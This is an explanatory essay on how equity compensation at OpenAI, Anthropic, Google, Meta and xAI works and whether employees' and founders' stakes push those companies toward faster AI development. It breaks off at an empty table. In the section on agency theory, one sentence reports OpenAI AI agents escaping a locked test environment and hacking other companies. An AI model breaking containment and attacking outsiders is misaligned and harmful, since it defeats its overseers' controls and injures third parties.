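# Do employees' equity stakes push AI companies to go faster?

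## How are AI company employees paid in equity, and when does it become money?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay their staff partly in salary and partly in equity. Equity means ownership in the company, or a contractual right whose value follows the company's value. Young Silicon Valley companies short of cash have offered recruits equity for decades. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, equity had risen so much in value by late 2026 that many employees held stakes worth millions of dollars. The same employees train and test the models, and sometimes argue over whether to release them. Whether their equity pushes them or their employers to go faster depends first on what they hold and when they can turn it into money.

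Equity pay mostly comes as stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option (the exercise price). If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it for less than it is worth and keep the difference. If it never does, there is no point in exercising the option. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met set conditions, usually working for a certain length of time. The holder pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does. Anthropic's employees may hold options, RSUs, shares or a mixture, depending on their role, tenure and grant documents, according to *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide for them by the wealth manager Aspiriant.

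### OpenAI's profit units and what replaced them

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. For years, it gave employees profit participation units (PPUs), which are rights to a share of the subsidiary's profits, instead of RSUs or options, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn’t selling equity* explained.

The subsidiary also capped returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. OpenAI negotiated the cap for later investors case by case, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the company's statements on the subject. In 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was by then a single-digit multiple. OpenAI's 2019 announcement applied a cap to employees as well, but the post's author could not work out how employee equity worked in practice.

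In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman said the company would replace its capped structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate the field, but that there were now many competitors. *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025), an opinion column in Advisor Perspectives, took this to mean the end of the 100-fold cap, and the final terms support that reading. On 28 October 2025 the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders in the new company own "the same type of traditional stock", which shares proportionally in any rise in value.

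The change removes a limit on how much employees can gain. Under a cap, growth beyond a certain valuation adds nothing to the holder's wealth, whereas ordinary shares can keep gaining value. A 100-fold gain was a realistic possibility. People who had acquired OpenAI equity seven years earlier saw its value rise by more than that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

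### How a funding round sets the price

A private company has no market price. It gets a valuation when it sells new shares to investors. The two sides agree on a price per share, and the reported valuation is that price multiplied by all the shares in existence. For example, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), an article for personnel managers, gives OpenAI's agreed value before the new money in its March 2026 round as $730 billion. Investors added $122 billion, which brought the valuation to $852 billion. They therefore bought about a seventh of the company, and the price they paid per share became the nominal price of all the other shares, including employees', although nobody had offered to buy those.

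People call this paper value because an employee with a million dollars of private shares can't spend them and often can't sell them. Forge Global, a platform for trading private shares, tells would-be buyers in *Anthropic IPO* that it arranges no deal in a private company's stock without that company's explicit approval, and that Anthropic has warned against transfers it has not approved. The next funding round may also put a lower price on the same shares.

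### Two grants of equal value

Two hypothetical employees join the same company on the same day, when a share is worth $10. The first receives 10,000 RSUs, worth $100,000. The second receives options with an exercise price of $10. She would gain nothing by exercising them immediately, but the share price could rise over the coming years, so the company values each option at $5, a plausible figure for a young and volatile firm. She therefore receives 20,000 options for the same $100,000 of pay. The example ignores tax for now and assumes that both grants have fully vested and that the company issues no new shares, so the share price moves in proportion to the valuation.

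| | Share price | 10,000 RSUs | 20,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| At grant | $10 | $100,000 | $100,000 (estimate) |
| Valuation triples | $30 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Valuation then halves | $15 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

After the grant date, the last column is the number of options times the gap between the share price and the exercise price (20,000 × $20, then 20,000 × $5). Options with years left to run are worth somewhat more than this, because the share price may rise again. The RSUs tripled in value and then lost half of it, while the options quadrupled and then lost three-quarters. The options moved more because the fixed $10 exercise price is subtracted from the price of every share, so any change in the share price is a larger proportion of what is left. Had the price dropped to $8, the RSUs would still have been worth $80,000, but exercising the options would have lost money.

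The difference between options and shares fades once the share price is far above the exercise price. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for its stock-market listing in November 2026. Its outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.91, according to the company's filing, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report. If the $83 share price halved, the average option would lose about 52 per cent of its exercise value and a share would lose 50 per cent. Early employees' options therefore now behave almost exactly like shares, while options with an exercise price close to the current share price, usually held by recent recruits, rise and fall in value much more sharply.

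### From award to shares

The award fixes the number of units and, for options, the exercise price, which American companies normally set at the current fair value of an ordinary share. Private companies commonly establish that value through an appraisal called a Section 409A valuation, named after a section of the US tax code. *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a personal-finance guide from SmartAsset, explains the rules. An employee's start date can matter more than their rank. Anthropic's options from 2023 and earlier had an average exercise price of 52 cents, compared with $1.30 for those from 2024.

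The employee then earns the grant gradually, typically over four years, in a process called vesting. The schedule traditionally starts with a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. An employee who leaves normally loses whatever hasn't vested. For example, an employee granted 20,000 options with a one-year cliff keeps none if she leaves after 11 months. After 12 months, 5,000 have vested, after 24 months 10,000, and after four years all of them.

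AI companies have been shortening or removing the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish it, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. The headline is misleading, since new staff still earn their equity over time, starting on their first day. The stated purpose was to let newcomers take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any equity, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), which draws on the same report. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, Walker (2025), writing for Carta, a company that keeps private firms' share records,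 saw the change as a move in the competition for a small pool of engineers, and both explanations may well be true.

Anthropic's RSUs had to meet two conditions before they became shares. The first was a service condition, which takes four years to satisfy for most of the RSUs. The second was a "performance condition", an accounting term unrelated to employees' job performance. It required the US securities regulator to declare the company's listing documents effective, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reported from the prospectus. US tax generally falls on an RSU when the share arrives, so without the second condition staff would owe income tax on shares they couldn't sell. But it also meant that employees couldn't receive shares until the company went public, however long they had worked there.

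Options make the tax problem worse, because the holder must pay to exercise them and may also owe tax on the spread, the difference between the exercise price and the share's value on the day of exercise. US law treats the spread on a non-qualified option, the ordinary kind, as pay. On an incentive stock option, a tax-favoured kind, the spread can instead count towards the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that limits how much tax breaks can reduce a bill. If the holder later sells the shares in a qualifying sale, the gain is taxed as a capital gain.

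If the second employee's options are non-qualified and she exercises all of them at the $30 peak, she pays $200,000 for shares worth $600,000. She also owes tax on the $400,000 spread, which comes to $160,000 at an assumed rate of 40 per cent. If the valuation then halves before she can sell, she has spent $360,000 on shares worth $300,000. Waiting to exercise can also raise her tax bill, because the spread grows whenever the share price rises.

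### From shares to money

Employees of a private company usually turn their equity into money through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of it to investors or to the company at a set price. The company decides whether and when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The buyback used the share price from that March's funding round. OpenAI required sellers to have held their shares for two years. In autumn 2025 it raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request, The Decoder reported.

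OpenAI used to bring in outside buyers such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. In its August 2026 tender, it reportedly bought the shares itself, again at the valuation of the last round, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Such sales ease the pressure on staff who owe tax or want to buy a house, but they don't remove the desire for a public listing. Wilson quotes Ken Smythe, whose firm deals in private shares, as calling tenders "just a release valve for liquidity".

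An initial public offering (IPO) lists a company's shares on an exchange, where anyone can buy them and the price changes throughout the day. Anthropic chose the Nasdaq for its listing. In June 2026, OpenAI filed draft papers for a listing, but Altman has since ruled one out for that year, citing timing and AI safety, according to SmartAsset. OpenAI's staff still depend on tenders and whatever private sales the company allows.

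Even after a listing, insiders usually face a lock-up, a period when they can sell only some or none of their shares, to prevent a rush of sales from sinking the price. Lock-ups usually last 180 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*. Anthropic chose a staged release. The Business Times reported that employees other than the founders may sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results in early 2027. The seven founders must generally hold their shares until the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results or until a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first, though they can transfer up to 29 per cent earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

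A 10b5-1 plan, named after a US securities rule, is a written commitment that sets in advance how many shares a person will sell, at what price and on what date, so that they can't base the sale on inside knowledge. Mint reported that most Anthropic employees must use one after those first two windows, and that many of them must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, twice the 30-day minimum.

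Every form of equity these companies now use ties an employee's wealth to the company's valuation, and new options tie it most closely. Employees who leave early lose whatever has not vested. They can sell the rest only at times the company largely controls, because it decides when to hold tender offers and when to go public, and it negotiates the lock-up with its bankers. Anthropic's listing has reduced the company's control over when its staff can sell, but has not ended it. At OpenAI, that control still applies in full.

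## How much money do AI company employees have at stake?

Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have sold about $20 billion of equity through tender offers since late 2024, and they still hold equity worth many times that. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before its listing in November 2026, so outsiders can calculate the total value of its staff's outstanding awards. OpenAI filed its draft listing papers confidentially. Public information about its employees' wealth comes from press reports of individual sales and one executive's court testimony, so outsiders can't calculate an average stake per employee as they can for Anthropic.

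### What staff have been able to sell

The table marks a sale as "reported" if the press got the figures from unnamed sources, and as "disclosed" if Anthropic gave them in its filing.

| Sale | Size | Valuation | Limit per person | Who could sell | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | $10 million (the limit until autumn 2025) | Staff | Reported |
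| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | 20% of shares, up to $2 million | Current and former staff with two years' service | Reported |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $30 million | Staff who had held their shares for two years | Reported |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $380 billion | Unknown | Selected shareholders, including current and former staff | Disclosed |
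| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Unknown | Current and former staff | Reported |
| Anthropic, first day of trading, November 2026 | Up to 316 million shares ($26 billion at $83) | About $1.5 trillion | 10% of holdings | Non-founder directors and officers, current and former staff, consultants | Disclosed |

The sizes and valuations of OpenAI's sales come from *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg and CNBC. The last row shows the most that insiders were allowed to sell on the exchange that day, according to Financial Express, rather than a tender offer. It is unclear how many of them sold.

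About 75 people each sold the maximum of $30 million in shares in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, The Decoder reported. Together they received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total paid out.

In hindsight, Anthropic's April 2026 tender was a poor deal for the sellers, who received $25.91 a share. In May, new investors paid the equivalent of $58.90, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), and the listing price six months later was $83. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reported from the filing that insiders sold about 180 million shares. At $83, those shares would have been worth $14.9 billion instead of $4.66 billion. The sellers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela.

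Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock in that tender. 金融界, citing The Information, suggested that some staff held back from selling because they expected to do better after a listing. If so, they were right, and they also chose to keep more of their own money dependent on the company's growth.

### The $44 million average

Press coverage of the listing often put the average Anthropic employee's stake at about $44 million. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) explains the calculation. On 30 September 2026, outstanding stock options covered 1.77 billion shares and RSUs another 1.03 billion. At $83 each, those 2.8 billion shares come to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees.

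The calculation excludes the cost of exercising the options, but at an average of $2.91 a share that is only about $5 billion, or 2 per cent of the total. Vesting matters far more, because RSUs make up about $85 billion of the total and none had met their service condition by the day of the listing. Many of the options had not vested either. Reuters reported, citing the filing, that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. Those figures imply a share value of about $70. At $83, the vested gains would be roughly $87 billion, or $16 million per employee.

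Dividing by the current headcount also introduces errors. The $232.5 billion includes vested options kept by former employees, who are not among the 5,300, but it leaves out shares that staff already owned from exercising options earlier.

Individual stakes also vary very widely around the average, largely depending on when people joined. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the current staff joined later. An employee who received $1 million of stock at the price investors paid in March 2025, the equivalent of $5.61 a share, would have $14.8 million at $83 a share. A colleague who received $1 million of RSUs in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic valued them at about $64 each, would have $1.3 million. Employees outside research received equity too. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year and told applicants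 that equity would be a major part of the pay.

All of these sums depend on the share price. With 2.8 billion shares promised to a workforce of 5,300, each $1 change in the price moves the average stake by about $530,000. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. They later fell below $83, then recovered to almost $121 on 3 December, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. At $121, the average stake would be about $64 million.

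### How many Anthropic employees are millionaires?

Anthropic's filing doesn't show how equity is distributed among staff, so the distribution has to be estimated with models. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees, or 96 per cent, hold equity worth more than $1 million, according to Mint. It estimates that about 2,800 of them hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee holds somewhat more than $10 million, probably far less than the $44 million average.

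Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 people could hold at least $1 million. Hill's estimate is much higher, with about that many people above $10 million.

Much of the gap comes from what the two firms count. Sacra includes only vested equity, before tax, and assumes a valuation of $1.35 trillion, the middle of the price range Anthropic announced before the listing. It also includes former employees, which should raise its total. Hill counts the equity that current employees hold, and its total is so high for such a new workforce that it must include a lot of unvested stock. A recruit who joined in early 2026 with $3 million of unvested RSUs would be a millionaire in Hill's count and have nothing in Sacra's.

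Reuters could not verify either estimate. Mint (2026) reports another estimate, from investors, that at least 400 early employees hold stakes worth more than $100 million. That is a third lower than Hill's figure, but still about one employee in 13.

Sacra's approach comes closer to measuring what employees could keep if they resigned now, while Hill's is a better guide to what they could gain by staying if the share price holds. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

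### Founders and executives

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 240 million shares before the listing, according to Financial Express, which took the figures from the prospectus. At $83 a share, each stake was worth about $20 billion. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million, and kept more than 98 per cent of their holding. Their remaining stakes were worth some $139 billion in total, equal to more than half the value of all the options and RSUs outstanding. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares.

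The founders' control of the company barely depends on keeping those shares. They collectively hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), a founder can sell or give away up to 98 per cent of their stock before losing their say in how that share votes.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 with an exercise price of $1.30. Reuters valued them at roughly $1 billion before exercise costs and taxes, and he sold nothing in the offering. Some outside directors have much less at stake. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft finance chief Christopher Liddell each hold 9,410 shares through RSUs, worth about $780,000 at the listing price.

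At OpenAI, the best-documented stake belongs to Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from being a nonprofit. He said that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). That would be about 3.5 per cent of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, more than twice the share that each of Anthropic's founders holds in Anthropic. Forbes later put his whole fortune lower, at $25.5 billion, but still above Altman's (Park, *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*, 2026).

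Musk's lawyers argued that money had led Brockman to back Altman's plan for a for-profit company. They asked him whether his stake would be worth significantly more after OpenAI went public. "I’m not sure how those two are connected," he replied, according to *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* in The Indian Express. He also has outside interests connected to OpenAI's business. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of his family office, then worth $10 million, and he owned stock in the chipmaker Cerebras while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its chips.

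Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which is unusual for the head of a technology company. He has large investments elsewhere, including hundreds of millions of dollars in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has looked into working with OpenAI. He can still profit from OpenAI's growth through such investments, but less directly than Brockman does.

### OpenAI's listing moves to 2027

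OpenAI's employees have had to wait longer than Anthropic's for a public market in their shares. After the company filed its draft papers in June 2026, Altman leaned towards listing that September at a valuation of $1 trillion, while the finance chief, Sarah Friar, preferred to wait until 2027, according to the data firm PitchBook, cited in Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December, OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027.

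Altman had given timing and AI safety as his reasons for waiting, but by December OpenAI was also struggling to raise as much money as it wanted. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and the round was still open at the start of December, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Even at the lower valuation, employees' shares would be worth more than 40 per cent above the price OpenAI paid employees in August.

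OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report. People familiar with the matter blamed much of the shortfall on the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. So the value of employees' shares, and perhaps the date when they can sell them freely, depends partly on how well the next models do. Employees therefore have a reason to want a successful release, though not necessarily an early one.

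### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta also pay their AI staff in shares, but both companies make most of their money from advertising. As a simplified example, suppose AI models account for all of one company's value and a fifth of another's. If each AI business doubles in value, an employee with $10 million of shares gains $10 million at the first company and $2 million at the second. Google and Meta shares also trade publicly, so staff can generally sell them soon after they vest and put the money into something else.

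The contrast is weaker than it used to be. Exame reported that worries about AI spending and its returns have lowered the share prices of both Google and Meta. Google also owns part of Anthropic, the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so Google's employees have a small indirect stake in a rival. Even a modest rise in the share price can be worth millions to someone with a big enough stock grant, as it could be for the researchers who got exceptional offers from Meta in 2025.

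Employees of xAI are somewhere in between. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI before going public in June 2026. The listing reportedly made millionaires of about 4,400 of some 22,000 employees, or a fifth of the workforce, compared with the 96 per cent that Hill estimates for Anthropic. Many of the 4,400 had worked at SpaceX for more than a decade. The total includes people who build rockets and satellites, so we can't tell from it how xAI's researchers did. The value of the researchers' shares now depends on SpaceX's launch and satellite businesses as well as on AI.

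## How could owning equity push a person toward speed?

The usual argument for paying staff in equity comes from agency theory, the part of economics that studies people who act on someone else's behalf. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. Their interests differ, so the principal pays to monitor the agent, the agent pays to give assurances, and some loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal.

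In Jensen and Meckling's example, a manager who owns a whole company sells 5 per cent of it. Each dollar the company spends on his comforts now costs him only 95 cents, so he spends more. As his share shrinks further, he also has less reason to hunt for profitable new ventures, which they thought was probably the more important problem. Employee equity applies the same logic in reverse, giving staff who own part of the company a reason to care what it is worth.

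However, the principals in this theory are the shareholders, so equity gives staff a reason to serve the public only where shareholders and the public want the same thing. They often do, as when a useful and safe model is ready for release, or when a fault would drive customers away. Their interests differ when the harm falls on outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The victims' losses lower the value of OpenAI's shares only if lawsuits, regulators or wary customers cost OpenAI money as a result.

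### What dissent costs one employee

There is a strong objection to the idea that equity keeps staff quiet: one employee hardly moves the valuation. Suppose she holds $5 million of equity and a pause would cut the company's valuation by 30 per cent, which would cost her $1.5 million. Suppose also that if she speaks out, the chance of a pause rises by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The expected cost of her dissent is then

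$5,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0001 = $150.

Few people who think a model is dangerous would keep quiet to save $150. Economists have a similar puzzle about ordinary companies. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options To All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2001) calculated that in any firm with more than about ten workers, options give people below the top executives only a trivial incentive. Our employee owns one part in 300,000 of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so a dollar of waste costs her about a three-thousandth of a cent.

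The result depends on the size of the stake and, even more, on the holder's influence. The influence figures below are assumptions, and each row uses the same 30 per cent fall in valuation.

| Person | Stake | Rise in the chance of a pause | Expected cost of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in the example | $5 million | 0.01 points | $150 |
| Employee with Anthropic's average award | $44 million | 0.01 points | $1,320 |
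| Head of a safety team (hypothetical) | $100 million | 1 point | $300,000 |
| Anthropic founder | $20 billion | 10 points | $600 million |

What most employees say has little effect on the share price, so any bias toward speed must come mainly from other sources. Equity could influence their beliefs about risk, turn colleagues against dissenters, or affect who joins and stays. It could also work through the few leaders who control large decisions, or through the date of an upcoming sale.

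### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more favourably when it supports a belief one would gain from holding. The $150 calculation doesn't capture it, because a belief can be comforting whether or not it changes what the company does. An employee with $5 million in shares may already be planning to buy a house or make a large gift to charity. If she concludes that the company ought to stop, she has to doubt those plans and perhaps her choice of job. Because she has little influence, she would lose little by dissenting, but she would also lose little by wrongly concluding that all is well, since the company would probably have gone ahead anyway.

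Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) presents a mathematical model of how such beliefs spread. In the model, people feel hope or dread now about what they expect later, and they choose how to interpret and remember public news. Denial is contagious when it harms others, a principle Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". Someone who stands to lose from her colleagues' delusions finds the truth more painful to face, so she has more reason to join them, while someone who benefits from their delusions finds it easier to be realistic. In a hierarchy, both realism and denial spread from leaders to subordinates, because subordinates have to live with what the leaders decide.

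In the model, denial could spread among reasonable staff at an AI company whose leaders dismissed a serious danger. Realism would spread in the same way if the leaders took the danger seriously. The model does not show that denial has spread this way at any AI company.

People seldom notice their own motivated reasoning, so although an employee may truthfully say she never thinks about her shares when she argues for a delay, that is weak evidence that they don't influence her. But this also makes the accusation of bias too easy, because anyone can make it against anybody with something to gain, including campaigners whose income depends on public alarm. Equity is also only one source of bias, and others, such as friendships at work and pride in the product, would remain if the company paid everyone in cash.

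### Colleagues with money at stake

If the employee in the example works at Anthropic, her dissent costs her $150, but it costs the holders of the company's $232.5 billion in options and RSUs about $7 million in total. Each colleague's expected loss is small, but they may resent someone who seems to be trying to shrink their savings, and she alone would bear the consequences.

Suppose speaking out gives her a 1 per cent chance of losing her job while $2 million of her equity is unvested. That adds $20,000 to the expected cost, more than 130 times the loss from the lower share price. Poor reviews or exclusion from interesting projects could matter more to her than either sum.

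Colleagues could also push a person toward caution. In a company that recruits people who worry about AI, an employee may gain respect by raising a concern. Her equity may make her more persuasive, because her colleagues can see that she would lose money along with them.

### Who joins and who stays

Equity could tilt a workforce toward speed without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a company offers two equally good researchers $1 million in shares. One expects the share price to triple, while the other expects it to fall by 80 per cent because they think governments will have to halt development. The offer is worth $3 million to the optimist and $200,000 to the pessimist, so the company is more likely to hire the optimist even if the two care equally about money and safety.

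Studies of other industries make this route plausible. Oyer and Schaefer (2004) rejected incentives as the explanation for company-wide option plans. They found that the data were consistent with two other explanations, that options attract optimistic recruits (sorting) and that they help companies retain employees.

The effect of retention on speed is harder to predict. If the most worried employees resign, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with the pace. But unvested equity gives worried employees a reason to stay, so a company may keep internal critics it would have lost if it paid only in cash. A strong safety mission can also attract pessimists whom equity would not have attracted.

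### Leaders and deadlines

The direct incentive is much stronger for people who control large decisions. In the table, a founder who makes a pause ten percentage points more likely gives up an expected $600 million. The dollar figure probably exaggerates the pressure, since a founder who lost 30 per cent of a $20 billion stake would still have $14 billion and could live as before. Rivalry with other companies or belief in the mission may matter more than money. But if money sways a founder, it can change the company's course even when nobody else shares the bias.

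An upcoming tender offer or listing creates a different pressure, because it makes even a temporary delay expensive. Suppose the employee with $5 million may sell a tenth of her equity on a fixed date. A week before, the company announces a three-month pause and the price falls by 30 per cent, so she gets $350,000 for those shares instead of $500,000. When the price recovers completely by the spring, the shares she kept regain their value, but she doesn't get back the $150,000 she lost on the ones she sold.

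Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep offering better models to justify the valuations at which they planned to go public. A planned listing can also be a reason for caution, since an incident shortly before it could frighten investors. Both companies paused some training in the summer of 2026 while reportedly preparing to go public. Fortune (2026) noted, however, that they were also trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival.

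### Why options reward variance

Options add an incentive that ordinary shares lack. The holder gains from any rise in the share price above the exercise price but does not lose from falls below it, so she benefits from a wider spread between good and bad outcomes.

Suppose a company with an $80 share price must choose between two plans. The careful plan will certainly take the price to $90. The fast plan is equally likely to raise it to $150 or lower it to $20, for an average of $85.

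| Holding | Value under the careful plan | Average value under the fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| One share | $90 | $85 |
| One option with a $2.91 exercise price | $87.09 | $82.09 |
| One option with an $80 exercise price | $10 | $35 |

The fast plan is worse than the careful plan for shareholders and for people with old options that have low exercise prices, like those of Anthropic's early staff. But it is worth three and a half times as much as the careful plan to someone whose exercise price is $80.

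Jensen and Meckling described the same temptation in companies that borrow. Nobody, they wrote, would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to try long shots. He would keep most of the winnings and the lenders would bear most of the losses. Their algebra shows that he can profit even from a project that makes the company as a whole less valuable:

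gain to shareholders = loss to lenders − fall in the company's total value.

Lenders can anticipate this incentive, so they charge more or write limits into the loan, and the owner bears the cost. People whom an AI incident might harm have no such contract with the company, so they depend on regulation and the courts to make it take their losses into account.

Options reward a wide spread of outcomes rather than speed itself, so they would favour a slow, unconventional line of research if it had the wider spread. Employees who have most of their savings in one company may also prefer the safer plan because, as Oyer and Schaefer point out, workers dislike risk. The people with the most to gain from a gamble are usually recent recruits with high exercise prices, who rarely choose the company's strategy.

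### Slowing alone and slowing together

The calculations so far assume that a pause lowers the company's valuation, but that depends on what its rivals do. In a unilateral slowdown, one company delays training or release while the others continue. In a coordinated slowdown, all the leading companies slow together, by agreement or by law.

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and best researchers, as Rodriguez (2026) explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A month's pause now puts competitors about a month ahead, but Rodriguez argued that it might put them several months ahead if their AI could do all of their research. Companies have written this concern into their safety policies. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 so that it no longer commits to pausing work on a potentially dangerous model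 if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one.

When every company slows, none gains that lead, and each can keep selling the models it has. Maya Mikhailov, head of the software company Savvi AI, argued in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that the leading companies could profit from a slowdown. They would save billions in training costs, and most business customers don't come close to using the newest models' full capacity. They might also get regulation that hurt their cheaper Chinese and open-weight rivals (those whose models anyone can download). Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who still holds equity in the company, told Fortune (2026) that the main winners of the current race were chip suppliers such as Nvidia. If so, a shared slowdown would let AI companies keep money they now spend on chips just to stay level with one another.

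But investors have paid for growth as well as for existing products, and a long slowdown could disappoint investors in all the companies at once. If an agreement left out a capable competitor, the companies that joined would also face some of the disadvantages of slowing alone. For the employee with $5 million in equity, a coordinated slowdown that saved enough money to raise valuations by 5 per cent would bring in $250,000, while one that lowered them by 20 per cent would cost her $1 million. It isn't obvious which is more likely. A colleague with new options at the current share price needs the price to rise, so he could lose out even if valuations stayed the same.

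*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two competing firms would want to stop development together. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier also risks a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. If its rival stood still at the same level, a firm would keep going as long as further development raised its profits at a faster yearly rate than the yearly risk of disaster. It would continue if profits grew by 20 per cent a year and the risk was 5 per cent. If profits grew by 5 per cent and the risk was 20 per cent, it would want to stop, but only if its rival stopped too. If it stopped alone, the rival would keep creating the danger while taking some of its profits.

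Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing to race, whatever the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that describes firms when the risk is low. When the risk is high, both firms would rather stop together, but doubt about whether the other has really stopped prevents them. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, both may race on indefinitely. They treat each firm as a single decision-maker, but an employee whose wealth follows the firm's profits would have the same financial reason to want a stop that both sides could verify.

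Company leaders have expressed that preference publicly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

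Such an agreement could face legal trouble because it might be profitable, and companies that profit from jointly holding back a product can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of US antitrust scrutiny may deter even cooperation that demonstrably improves safety.

### Telling the routes apart

Each route predicts something different about what staff believe, say or do, although every prediction has a rival explanation.

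| Route | What one would expect to see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
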